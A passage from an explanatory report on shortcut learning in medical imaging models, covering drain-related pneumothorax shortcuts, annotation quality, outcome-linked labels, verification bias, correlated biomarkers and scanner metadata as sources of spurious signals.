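The fall from 0.94 to 0.77 looks like reliance on drains, but wrong labels could account for much of it. Oakden-Rayner's review of the collection, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), checked 50 images per label and found the pneumothorax label much less reliable in images without a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give a positive predictive value of 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without, which most naturally means that 90% and 60% of the labels were correct. Suppose that the model scores the wrongly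 labelled patients like any other patient without a pneumothorax, which gives an AUC of 0.5 for that part. The AUC of 0.94 for drained cases then implies about 0.99 for the real pneumothoraces among them. A model that ranked every real pneumothorax equally well, with or without a drain, would have a drain-free AUC of

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.79

which is close to the reported 0.77. The 60% is a rough estimate from a small sample. Even if the true share were 74%, though, label errors would bring the AUC down to 0.86, almost half of the way. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues themselves list better labels on the drained images among their reasons for expecting a gap. The best-known example of a shortcut in medical imaging is therefore less conclusive than the two AUCs suggest, and several blinded readings of the drain-free images would help to settle it.

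In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen repeated the test on CheXpert, and they released their drain marks. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging marked drains independently, reviewed their disagreements and discarded any image they could not agree on. The researchers trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, using Oakden-Rayner's drain marks for the latter. Each test set had 300 pneumothorax images and 300 others. The table gives the mean AUCs after training on 24,000 images.

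| Pneumothorax images in the test set | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

More training data didn't remove the gap. On CheXpert it was 10 points with 4,000 training images and 8 points with 24,000.

The other 300 images in each test set contained no drains, so this experiment covers only one of the two kinds of discordant case and can't show whether the model raises false alarms for patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. This omission is serious because a small pneumothorax or a wrong positive label can lower the score for drain-free disease, but neither can cause a false alarm in a patient without the disease.

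*Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's next release, a larger set of annotations called NEATX. Two authors without medical backgrounds studied guidelines, then marked drains in 3,709 ChestX-ray14 images and four types of tube in 1,011 PadChest images. Excluding images on which either was uncertain left 3,543 from ChestX-ray14. In PadChest, agreement with the existing labels (kappa) was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes and 0.72 for chest drains, but only moderate for feeding tubes and breathing tubes. A drain detector trained on the non-expert annotations had an AUC of 0.92 on similar annotations and 0.90 on held-out images marked by a radiologist. By contrast, ChestX-ray14's disease labels, which were derived from reports, agreed at most moderately with three sets of expert readings, and hardly at all for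 pneumonia.

So careful people without medical training can mark drains usefully. Cheplygina and colleagues doubt that crowd workers paid by the task would put in the same effort, and they warn against using such marks to claim that one algorithm beats another. An audit is also an evaluation, so an expert should at least check a sample of the marks. All the ChestX-ray14 images in NEATX carry a pneumothorax label, so it still has no drain marks for ChestX-ray14 images without that label. *Slicing Through Bias* had to leave patients without pneumothorax out of part of its drain analysis because it lacked marks for them.

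### Do lesion marks make a model rely on the lesion?

Developers can also use lesion marks to train models. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (published in a journal in 2022), tested whether this makes a model rely less on shortcuts. They collected 34,501 chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, and radiologists drew boxes around the lesions for nine findings. They trained one network, CheXNet, on yes-or-no labels for each image and another, CheXDet, on the boxes, using 28,673 images for each. A further 2,922 images from the same hospital formed the internal test set.

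The boxes made no significant difference to the AUC on the internal test when both networks had at least 40% of the training images, but they did at other hospitals. CheXNet's AUC for fractures was 0.93 on the internal test but 0.51 on images from ChestX-ray14 and 0.55 on PadChest, while CheXDet reached 0.67 and 0.78 on the two external datasets. On PadChest, the boxes also helped with nodules, masses and pneumonia, but not significantly with the other five findings. Adding 179,919 CheXpert images with report labels to CheXNet's training left its fracture AUC on the ChestX-ray14 images at 0.51.

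The boxes may not fully explain CheXDet's better results. CheXDet also had a different design and received larger images (768 pixels across instead of 512), which alone might help with fractures and nodules. The radiologists had the report at hand when they drew the boxes, so the boxes would not count as independent in an audit. Outsiders also cannot mark the drains in the training images to look for particular shortcuts, because the dataset card, *Dataset 1 (DS1)* (2022), rules out releasing those images.

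Luo and colleagues conclude that CheXNet relied on patterns other than the lesions, partly because its saliency maps rarely matched the boxes. On a localisation score with a maximum of 1, CheXNet got 0.13 for pneumothorax on the internal test and CheXDet got 0.87. But this score predicts performance on other datasets poorly. For enlarged hearts, the scores on ChestX-ray14 were 0.08 and 0.79, yet both networks had an AUC of 0.91 on PadChest. For nodules, the localisation scores were about equal, at 0.31 and 0.30, yet CheXDet's AUC on PadChest was 0.78 against CheXNet's 0.66. The matching rule is part of the reason. In one example, CheXNet's saliency map covered only the left side of an enlarged heart. That area is relevant, but the map can fail a rule that requires a close fit with a box around the whole heart.

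A close match between a heat map and an annotation is also weak evidence that the model relied on the annotated lesion. A chest drain often crosses the pneumothorax it is treating, so a heat map centred on the drain can overlap a perfect outline of the pneumothorax. To find out whether the pneumothorax drove the output, researchers have to alter it or the drain in the image and see whether the output changes.

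### Can software do the annotating?

Marking by hand is slow, so researchers often mark a few images and have a classifier label the rest. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) used no hand marks. It searched MIMIC-CXR reports for words that refer to drains, trained a detector on the results and ran it on ChestX-ray14. Kina and Petersen trained their drain detector for CheXpert on the Copenhagen marks. Its AUC was 0.84 on 60 test images, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.94. They kept only images with very high or very low detector scores, which avoids many errors but leaves an audit with the most obvious cases.

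*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector, designed by an AI coding agent, that reached 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on held-out NEATX images. The paper applies it to the rest of ChestX-ray14 and to images from other hospitals, and notes that the resulting labels may contain some noise. That noise could be considerable. With 100% sensitivity, all the errors on the test images were false alarms, so the detector wrongly marked at least 2.9% of the drain-free ones. In the hypothetical set of 10,000 used earlier, 9,310 patients had neither a drain nor a pneumothorax. A false-alarm rate of 2.9% would move 270 of them into the cell for drains without pneumothorax. That cell should contain only 190 patients, so more than half the patients in it would be there by mistake.

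Errors like these usually make reliance look smaller than it is. Let a be the share of images marked "drain" that really have one, and b the share marked "no drain" that really have none. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the diagnostic model's, then

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

The same example has 400 drained and 100 drain-free pneumothoraces. A detector that is right 90% of the time in each group marks 370 images as drained, 360 of them correctly, and 130 as drain-free, 90 of them correctly. The multiplier is 0.97 + 0.69 − 1, or about 0.67, so a true gap of 20 points in sensitivity would appear as 13.

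The formula fails if both networks miss the same faint tubes, which is a real possibility because several of these drain detectors use DenseNet-121, the same network design as the pneumothorax models in the Adelaide and Copenhagen studies. A further problem is that *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* uses marks made by hand for patients with pneumothorax and marks made by a detector for patients without, so any difference between the two methods coincides with the diagnosis.

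*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reduces hand labeling further. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers. The researchers compute one average list from a few expert-marked images with a device and another from a few without. Each remaining image gets the label of the average closer to its own list. An auditor would still need a separate sample of hand-marked images, including some from healthy patients, to measure the error rate.

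Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation in the Era of Large Language Models* that language models can generate accurate labels at scale from reports and suitable prompts, whereas older software needed custom training for each use. But a label that matches the report can still be wrong about the image. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, even a radiologist reading the reports reached a kappa of at most 0.43 against the image readers. A language model that extracts only what the report states would face the same limit.

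Jain and colleagues overcame this limit by training a language model to predict, from the report, what a vision network had detected in the image. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) reports that their model achieved an F1 of 0.73 against readers' labels, compared with 0.55 for the next best labeller. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct. The model's labels are therefore better for training, but auditors should be wary of using them. If the vision network relied on drains, the language model may have learned to infer a pneumothorax from the mention of a drain, and the reference labels would then contain the same shortcut the audit is testing for.

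Some shortcuts aren't visible, so no annotator can mark them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that sorting test images by recorded attributes misses failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from, and its overall sensitivity was 98.5%. They suggest that the network used scanner hardware, image processing or text markers. An annotator could mark the text, but would usually need the hospital's records to identify the scanner or the processing.

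## What does linkage to patient outcomes add?

Even a panel of blinded radiologists can record only what people see in an image. If a model flags an X-ray that every radiologist called clear, it may have found disease they missed or raised a false alarm, but both count as errors when the model is scored against their labels. When the model and the radiologists agree, they may all be wrong. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs evidence from outside the image, such as a later biopsy, diagnosis or death.

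Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Readers find 80 of them and wrongly mark 20 healthy patients as diseased. One model copies the readers' labels exactly. Another finds all 100 diseased patients and raises no false alarms.

| Model | Scored against the readers | Scored against the true diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the readers | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 100% | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 97.8% |
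| Finds the disease | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 97.8% | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 100% |

The worse model scores higher against the readers' labels. Adding readers helps only where their mistakes differ. If the disease is too faint for anyone to see, or if all the readers treat a drain as a sign of pneumothorax, a majority vote doesn't correct the error.

### What does each type of outcome establish?

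The table ranks six outcomes by how directly they show that a patient had the disease at the time of the image.

| Outcome | What it establishes | When it becomes available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Diseased cells in the sampled tissue | Days to weeks | Few patients without a suspicious finding have one, and the needle can miss |
| Laboratory test | A substance, germ or mutation in a sample | Hours to weeks | Methods and cutoffs differ |
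| Registered cancer | A doctor diagnosed cancer by a certain date | Months to years | Undiagnosed cancers don't appear, and some begin after the image |
| Later event, such as a heart attack | The patient came to a harm that the disease can cause | Days to years | Treatment may prevent it, and other diseases can cause it |
| Death | The patient died by a certain date | Days to decades | The cause is often unclear |
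| Patient-reported symptom | How the patient feels | The same day | Many things outside the image affect it |

How types of evidence rank depends on the question. A pain score is the best available evidence of whether a patient is in pain, but it is poor evidence of joint damage.

Curators must also choose a time window after the scan for counting registered cancers and later events. A short window misses slow-growing tumours, including some of the interval cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, while a long one includes tumours that didn't exist at the time of the scan. The safest option is to store the date of each event so that auditors can try several windows.

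Several of these outcomes also depend on human judgement, since a pathologist reads the biopsy and a doctor decides what to write on a death certificate. Laboratory results depend on the method used. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists at least four laboratory methods used to label a single tumour property, and describes a case in which a model may have agreed poorly with one test because of a real biological difference between two tests. An auditor who knows only that a label is "molecular" can't tell such a disagreement from a failure of the model.

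Even a familiar diagnosis may not correspond to an obvious variable in a database. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan ask which variable should represent a heart attack. Candidates include troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and a characteristic change in the heart's electrical activity on an electrocardiogram (ECG), but neither is the same as a blocked artery.

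### The argument for learning from outcomes

In *Health Data Platforms*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue for building medical datasets around outcomes. They point out that doctors produce most of the diagnoses and notes in a hospital record, and so probably use them fairly well already. Images contain more information than doctors are likely to use. A model that learns from what happened to the patients might discover this unused information, which it could not do by learning from doctors' readings of the images.

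They helped to build Nightingale Open Science, a non-profit platform that gives researchers access to images linked to outcomes. One of Nightingale Open Science's design principles is that every image has at least one outcome that records what happened to the patient, "not a doctor's interpretation of the image". It launched in December 2021 with five datasets, which together held more than 40 terabytes:

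- ECG recordings, for diagnosing "silent" heart attacks that patients never noticed
- ECG recordings, for distinguishing types of cardiac arrest
- microscope images of breast tissue, for identifying high-risk cancers
- chest X-rays, for predicting fractures and pain
- chest X-rays, for deciding which emergency patients with COVID-19 need care most urgently

Both researchers also own shares in Dandelion Health, a company that leases access to hospital data, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. One part of it is weaker for audits than for medicine in general. They write that standard protocols make a chest X-ray in India look much like one in San Francisco, and that differences between machines are small compared with differences in how doctors record diagnoses. But Rafferty and Rajan's network could nearly always identify which public collection an X-ray came from, so a model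 can use differences as a shortcut even when they are too small to matter to a radiologist.

In a study published in January 2021, researchers tried learning from a patient-reported outcome, knee pain. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays show similar damage. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the usual grading system misses. Under that system, the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, radiologists grade arthritis from 0 to 4. The scale dates from the 1950s and came from work on white British patients.

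The study used knee X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the dataset later used in the experiment on beans and beer. The researchers trained a network to predict each knee's pain score from the X-ray, then tested it on 1,295 people they had kept out of training. Its predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Both figures are low, but the main question was about the racial gap in pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The grade therefore explained 9% of the gap and the network's prediction 43%.

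The researchers checked for several shortcuts. The network's output still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and also after they adjusted for the clinic, age, sex, body mass index and other personal details. They also tested the network on each of the five recruitment sites after training it on the other four. In these tests, it explained an average of 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade.

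These checks make it likely that the X-rays contain information about pain that the grade omits, but they don't show how much of the 43% comes from the knee. Hill, Koback and Schilling's networks could predict a patient's race from X-rays in the same collection. If the pain network encodes race too, adjusting for its output partly adjusts for race itself, which shrinks the gap for a reason unrelated to joint damage.

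In one of the study's experiments, the researchers trained a network on data with no Black patients, so it couldn't have learned that Black patients report more pain. It explained about 21% of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on mixed groups of the same size averaged about 44%, or 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers credit the difference to the diversity of the training data. That may be right, but a learned link between race and pain would produce the same difference, so the 21% is the firmer figure.

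The researchers also couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using. Nineteen features graded by radiologists together accounted for 73% of the variation in its predictions. The pain scores are a reason to investigate the remaining 27%, but identifying what explains it would take new annotations of the joint or experiments that alter the image.

### Who receives the test?

Every participant in the knee study filled in the questionnaire, but doctors order a biopsy or an invasive heart test only for patients they suspect of having the disease. Giving only some patients the test that establishes the diagnosis causes a distortion called verification bias.

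Suppose 1,000 patients have a blocked heart artery, 600 of them with chest pain and 400 without. Doctors test 80% of those with chest pain and 10% of the others, which gives 480 and 40 confirmed cases. A model that relies heavily on chest pain finds 90% of the blockages in patients who have it and 30% in patients who don't, so its true sensitivity is 66%. Among the confirmed cases, it finds 432 of the 480 and 12 of the 40, so its measured sensitivity is 85%. Because doctors tested so few patients without chest pain, the confirmed cases exclude most of the blockages that would show the model's reliance on it.

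If the dataset records everything that influenced the decision to test, an auditor can correct this by dividing each count by the chance of being tested:

(432/0.8 + 12/0.1) / (480/0.8 + 40/0.1) = 660/1,000 = 66%

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because each of the 40 patients without chest pain now stands for ten. It also fails if doctors decided whom to test using information the dataset lacks, and it can't help with the kinds of patients doctors never test, because their chance of being tested is zero.

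Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) faced this problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. The definitive test for a blockage is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries and injects dye that shows up on X-ray. Doctors ordered it, or an exercise test that can lead to it, after only 2.9% of visits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict the test's result from 16,405 items in the hospital record, such as earlier diagnoses, laboratory results and the patient's main symptom. They counted a result as positive if the patient then received a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery, so the label still depended partly on a cardiologist's decision.

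Among tested patients, the model ranked risk well. The share of positive results rose from 1% in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk to 55% in the tenth with the highest. Applying the model to untested patients gave implausible results. The evaluation data contained 266 positive tests, but the model's predictions implied about 2,738 more among untested high-risk patients.

Much of that excess probably came from information the doctors had but the model lacked. For some patients, the researchers could add the ECG, which the doctors had seen. This lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, including all the untested patients at highest risk. A dataset without the ECG would therefore make doctors look far more careless than they were.

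Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted major adverse cardiac events, which include late diagnoses of a blockage with damage to the heart muscle, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients but 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk. Commonly used guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk exceeds 2%. The highest-risk group was 0.15% of the untested patients, or roughly 100 visits, so the 15.6% has a margin of error of about ±7 points. Even the bottom of that range is well above 2%.

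The doctors might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. If so, they would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, or a troponin test. The researchers therefore looked separately at high-risk patients who had received neither a heart-artery test nor an ECG, and found an event rate of 4.3%. For those without a troponin test, it was 6.6%. Both rates are lower than the 7.5% for the comparable high-risk group as a whole, so the doctors did have information the model lacked, but both still exceed the 2% threshold.

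The researchers also used the fact that some emergency shifts test more patients than others. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points (roughly a third) less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least. Across all patients, extra testing had no significant effect on deaths. This comparison assumes that the staff on a shift affect survival only through testing. That is hard to prove, but if the shifts that tested more also gave better care in general, low-risk patients should have benefited too.

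Later events can show that a group of untested patients contained missed disease, but they can't show which individuals had a blockage, so they can't replace the missing test results. An auditor who wants to know whether an ECG model relies on a shortcut should separately report its performance against test results and against later events, and check whether the shortcut also influenced who was tested.

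### Treatment, lost patients and unrecorded deaths

A later event is a misleading label for patients in whom treatment prevented it. In the hypothetical set of 10,000 chest X-rays, 400 patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 100 did not. Suppose the two groups are equally ill, and 30% of patients get worse within a week if they have no drain, compared with 6% if they have one. Then 24 drained patients and 30 undrained patients get worse. If the label is "got worse within a week", a model that correctly flags all 500 pneumothoraces is scored as having 446 false alarms. About 96 of these are patients who would have got worse without their drain.

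The label also creates a new shortcut that works in the opposite direction. Among patients with a pneumothorax, a drain now predicts a good outcome, so a model trained on this label might lower its score when it detects a drain. Auditors can catch this only if the dataset records the date and type of each treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's comparison largely avoided the problem because cardiologists insert stents only after a test, so the untested patients had not received stents.

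Some patients are also lost to follow-up. In the heart study, non-fatal events counted only if the patient returned to the same health system, so the true rates may be higher than the reported ones. A patient with no recorded event may have been healthy for a year or may have moved away after a week. The dataset should therefore record the last date each patient's condition was known. Auditors can then count each patient's follow-up only to that date, although this works only if patients who leave have about the same risk as those who stay.

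Deaths are easier to trace, but hospital records alone are not enough. Many American health systems record a death only if it happens in the hospital, and about two-thirds of US deaths happen elsewhere. Mullainathan and Obermeyer identified deaths from Social Security records instead.

Uneven linkage can itself create a shortcut. Suppose that two hospitals contribute 10,000 patients each and that 6% die at both. One hospital links its patients to a national death register and records all 600 deaths, while the other records only the 200 that happen on its own wards. The first hospital then supplies 75% of the recorded deaths but 49% of the patients listed as alive. By the formula given earlier, a model that recognises the hospital and nothing else has an AUC of

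1/2 + (0.75 − 0.49)/2 = 0.63

although patients at both hospitals were equally likely to die. Curators can prevent this by using the same register for every site, or by limiting the outcome to a period and region that all the sites cover equally well.

### Why accurate labels can still reward shortcuts

Even a perfectly accurate label doesn't stop a model from using a shortcut, because other features can still accompany that label in the data.

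In cancer pathology, for example, laboratories test tumours for biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, to help choose a treatment. These tests cost money, so developers train models to predict the result from an ordinary microscope slide. A *Nature Biomedical Engineering* study of these models, led by Muhammad Dawood, was published in March 2026, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*. The researchers compared leading methods on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”*.

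For example, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur in tumours that also have microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of copying errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A model can therefore learn to predict BRAF mutations from the appearance of MSI. Suppose that 60% of tumours with a BRAF mutation have MSI, compared with 10% of those without, and that every laboratory result is correct. A model that detects MSI perfectly but uses no other information about BRAF would have an AUC of 0.75. Among tumours with MSI, its AUC would be 0.5 because it would give them all the same score.

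The Warwick researchers ran this kind of check on real models and found that accuracy fell substantially within subgroups, such as only high-grade breast cancers or only tumours with MSI. Technology Networks gives no figure for the fall. The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions* adds that performance often depended on related biomarkers, on the tumour's grade (how abnormal its cells look) or on its total number of mutations. Many biomarkers tend to occur together, while others rarely do, so a model could rely on many such correlations.

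The researchers also compared the models with predictions based only on tumour grade, which pathologists already assess. For certain biomarkers, the models' accuracy was just over 80%, against about 75% for grade alone, a gain of only about five percentage points. Kim Branson, a co-author at the drug company GSK, argues that a model with no advantage over a pathologist's grade has merely automated a shortcut.

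A model's accuracy can fall within subgroups even when the model relies on a valid signal. If a mutation raises tumour grade by making the cells look more abnormal, comparing only high-grade tumours removes part of the real signal. The same comparison removes a shortcut if grade accompanies the mutation for other reasons. The accuracy figures are the same in both cases, so a biologist has to judge which explanation is right for each biomarker. Whether the signal is acceptable may also depend on how the model is used. A model that recognises MSI could help to decide which samples to test first, but it can't replace a BRAF test for a patient whose treatment depends on that gene.

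The Warwick results are compatible with slides containing molecular information. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, concludes that together the studies support the idea that models can extract such information from routine slides. High overall accuracy is weak evidence for this, because a model that detects only a correlated biomarker can also achieve it. Accuracy among tumours with the same grade and the same related biomarker results is stronger evidence. Measuring it requires a dataset that records the grade and those results for every sample, alongside the biomarker the model is meant to predict.

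## What does acquisition metadata add?

In the BRAF example, the shortcut came from a related biomarker, but it could also come from the equipment. If most of the mutated tumours came from a hospital with one brand of slide scanner, a model could learn to predict the mutation from that scanner's colours, even if every laboratory result were correct. Acquisition metadata lets an auditor check whether scanner and mutation status are linked.

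### What does a DICOM header record?

Hospitals store most medical images in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) format. A DICOM file contains the pixels and a header made up of structured fields. The scanner fills in most of these fields, and staff type in some of the others.

| Kind of fact | Examples | Where it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Manufacturer, model, serial number, software version | Header |
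| Settings | Tube voltage, tube current and exposure time for X-rays; field strength for MRI | Header |
| Reconstruction | Slice thickness; the kernel, a filter that makes a CT image sharper or smoother | Header |
| View | Whether the beam passed from front to back or from back to front | Header, often incomplete |
| Place and time | Hospital, date and time | Header, until someone de-identifies the file |
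| Request | Who ordered the scan, why, and how urgently | Ordering system |
| Patient's situation | Ward, intensive care, arrival by ambulance | Admission records |

Some header fields describe the patient as well as the machine. For example, many X-ray systems raise the exposure for a larger body, so a high exposure may only mean that the patient is heavy.

### How does equipment come to accompany disease?

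Hospitals don't assign patients to scanners at random. Suppose a hospital has one CT scanner beside the emergency department and another in an outpatient clinic. The emergency scanner takes 3,000 head scans a year, 20% of which show bleeding, and the clinic's scanner takes 7,000, of which 2% do. Then 81% of the patients with bleeding were scanned on the emergency scanner, compared with 26% of those without. By the formula given earlier, a model that recognises only the scanner has an AUC of 1/2 + (0.81 − 0.26)/2, or about 0.78.

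The scanner's serial number in the header is enough to expose this model, because the model's AUC is 0.5 among patients scanned on the same machine. The serial number isn't enough if the model responds to something about emergency patients themselves, such as a neck collar. Some patients on each scanner will have collars, and they are more likely to be bleeding, so the shortcut still works among patients scanned on the same machine. The auditor then needs to know how urgent the request was, which is why Badgeley and colleagues balanced order priority as well as scanner in their hip-fracture study.

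Pooling hospitals that see different patients has a similar effect, as in the COVID-19 datasets described earlier. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a 2023 review, also cites pneumonia models that had learned to identify where an X-ray was taken.

Equipment also changes over time. *Integrating Biological and Radiological Data in a Structured Repository* describes scans from the COSMOS lung-cancer cohort. In the early years, staff reconstructed scans with both a standard kernel and a lung kernel, and later with only the standard one. All slices were 2.5 mm thick in the first year, but later ones could be half that. If a curator labels patients by whether they had a registered cancer by a fixed date, the earliest patients will have had the most time to develop it, so thick slices would predict cancer. An auditor can detect this only if the dataset includes each scan's date or settings.

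Predicting disease from the header alone shows how much diagnostic information the header contains. *Meta-CLIP* (Luo, Sivanesan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 47,149 chest CT scans from CT-RATE, a public collection. Simple statistical models using 43 header attributes and no pixels reached a mean AUC of 0.724 across 18 findings. With seven fields chosen to describe the scanner and its settings, the mean was 0.593, and no single field exceeded 0.542. Much of the 0.724 may therefore come from fields that reflect the patients or the institution, which the researchers warn about, and the equipment itself offers only a weak shortcut in this collection. The test takes few resources, and a curator can run it before anyone trains an image model.

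The same paper gives results by manufacturer for an existing model, CT-CLIP. Its mean AUC was 0.731 over all 3,039 validation scans, and 0.741, 0.707 and 0.739 within the three manufacturer groups, an average of 0.730 when weighted by the number of scans. CT-CLIP probably gains very little from recognising the manufacturer, because a model that gained much from it would do worse within groups where every scan has the same manufacturer. It could still gain from recognising an individual machine or hospital.

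### Do networks use the traces that machines leave?

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a scanner's magnetic field strength matches the label perfectly. They used breast MRI scans from Duke University of more than 900 patients, all with invasive cancer. Each scan has about 250 slices, and the network had to distinguish slices with a tumour from those without. Some scanners had a field strength of 1.5 tesla and others 3 tesla. For training and validation, the researchers took tumour slices only from patients scanned at 1.5 tesla and tumour-free slices only from patients scanned at 3 tesla. They then tested the network on both kinds of slice from randomly chosen patients, where field strength no longer predicted the label.

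They repeated the experiment with other features in place of field strength. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network.

| Feature tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Image upside down or not | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause | 0.85 | 0.71 |
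| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |

In the field-strength experiment, the network called every 1.5-tesla slice positive and every 3-tesla slice negative. Ten repeats with different patients gave the same pattern, and so did a network of a different design. Ethnicity degraded performance much less, presumably because it is harder to detect in a slice of breast tissue. According to Won and colleagues, a person can't distinguish the two field strengths by eye, so an auditor needs the header to find this shortcut.

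The experiment shows that a network can learn field strength as a shortcut, but not how often this happens. In the original collection, every scan has both tumour and tumour-free slices, so field strength barely predicts the label. The researchers created the perfect link between the two by discarding one kind of slice from each patient.

*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conditions in an ordinary dataset because it also tested weaker links. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The study used calf images from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The images came from two devices of the same model at one German hospital.

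Broken sensors and electrical noise left visible patterns in the images. The researchers removed most of these, but a network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0. Even a patch 3 mm square was enough for an AUC of 0.98 with all six wavelengths of laser light and 0.74 with one. The disease was much harder to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77.

The researchers then trained disease models on data with different correlations between device and disease. When the correlation was zero, the models treated both devices alike, but at 0.25 they were already biased. In a group where half the people are ill and half are scanned on each device, a correlation of 0.25 means that 62.5% of the people on one device are ill, against 37.5% on the other. Predicting from the device alone would then give an AUC of 0.625, below the 0.77 available from signs of the disease itself, but the models still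 learned to use the device. At a correlation of 1, they used only the device.

Imbalances of 0.25 are plausible in a study with several hospitals, and Bender and colleagues note that they can arise by chance in a small study. These imbalances were artificial, though, because the two devices had similar proportions of ill and healthy people in the full dataset. The devices were also different versions of the model, so two identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

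The result affects which fields a dataset should keep. Manufacturer and model would be the same for both devices, so an auditor would need the serial number, or a code that replaces it, to distinguish them. A dataset from one device can have the same problem, because sensors wear out and software changes. If researchers recruit all their patients first and the healthy volunteers a year later, the age of the sensors could predict the disease. An auditor could detect this from the date and software version.

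### Exposure settings and the recognition of race

Metadata can also help explain a signal that nobody can find in the image. Networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which clinicians can't do. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reported in 2022 that body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and that the image models still reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index. For mammograms, age and tissue density together gave an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the image model. The obvious differences between patients' bodies therefore explained little of the models' ability to predict race.

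In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each X-ray to a count of how often each shade of grey occurs. This removes the shape of every organ, but a model could still identify race from the counts. Shades of grey depend on the body, the exposure and how the machine processes the image, so the acquisition settings were an obvious possible explanation.

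The direction of the X-ray beam is one acquisition variable that differs by patients' race. A table in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) shows that 75.9% of White patients' X-rays were taken from front to back, compared with 66.1% of Hispanic patients' and 68.9% of Black patients'. A model that used only beam direction would separate White from Hispanic patients with an AUC of 0.55, so beam direction can't account for much of the networks' success at predicting race.

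In 2024, William Lotter studied how acquisition settings such as exposure contribute to models' recognition of race from X-rays. *RadDiff* (2026), a paper on software that describes differences between sets of X-rays, summarises his finding that acquisition factors lead a model to rate patients of certain races as less abnormal and so miss disease in them. If so, recording and adjusting for these settings matters for patients as well as for explaining how models recognise race.

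Researchers still dispute how much of the signal comes from acquisition. *RadDiff* attributes race recognition largely to non-biological factors. The expert panel in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* left the question open, and mentioned environment, nutrition, unmeasured artefacts and average differences in bone density as possible explanations. A dataset with exposure settings would let researchers test this directly by checking whether a network can still recognise race in images taken on one machine with nearly the same settings.

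A model can perform poorly at a particular acquisition setting without relying on a shortcut, because the setting may hide the disease. In another study led by Lotter, acquisition settings for screening mammograms affected the performance of both AI and radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*. If radiologists miss the same cases on the same images, hidden disease is a more likely explanation than a shortcut.

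### How does metadata get lost?

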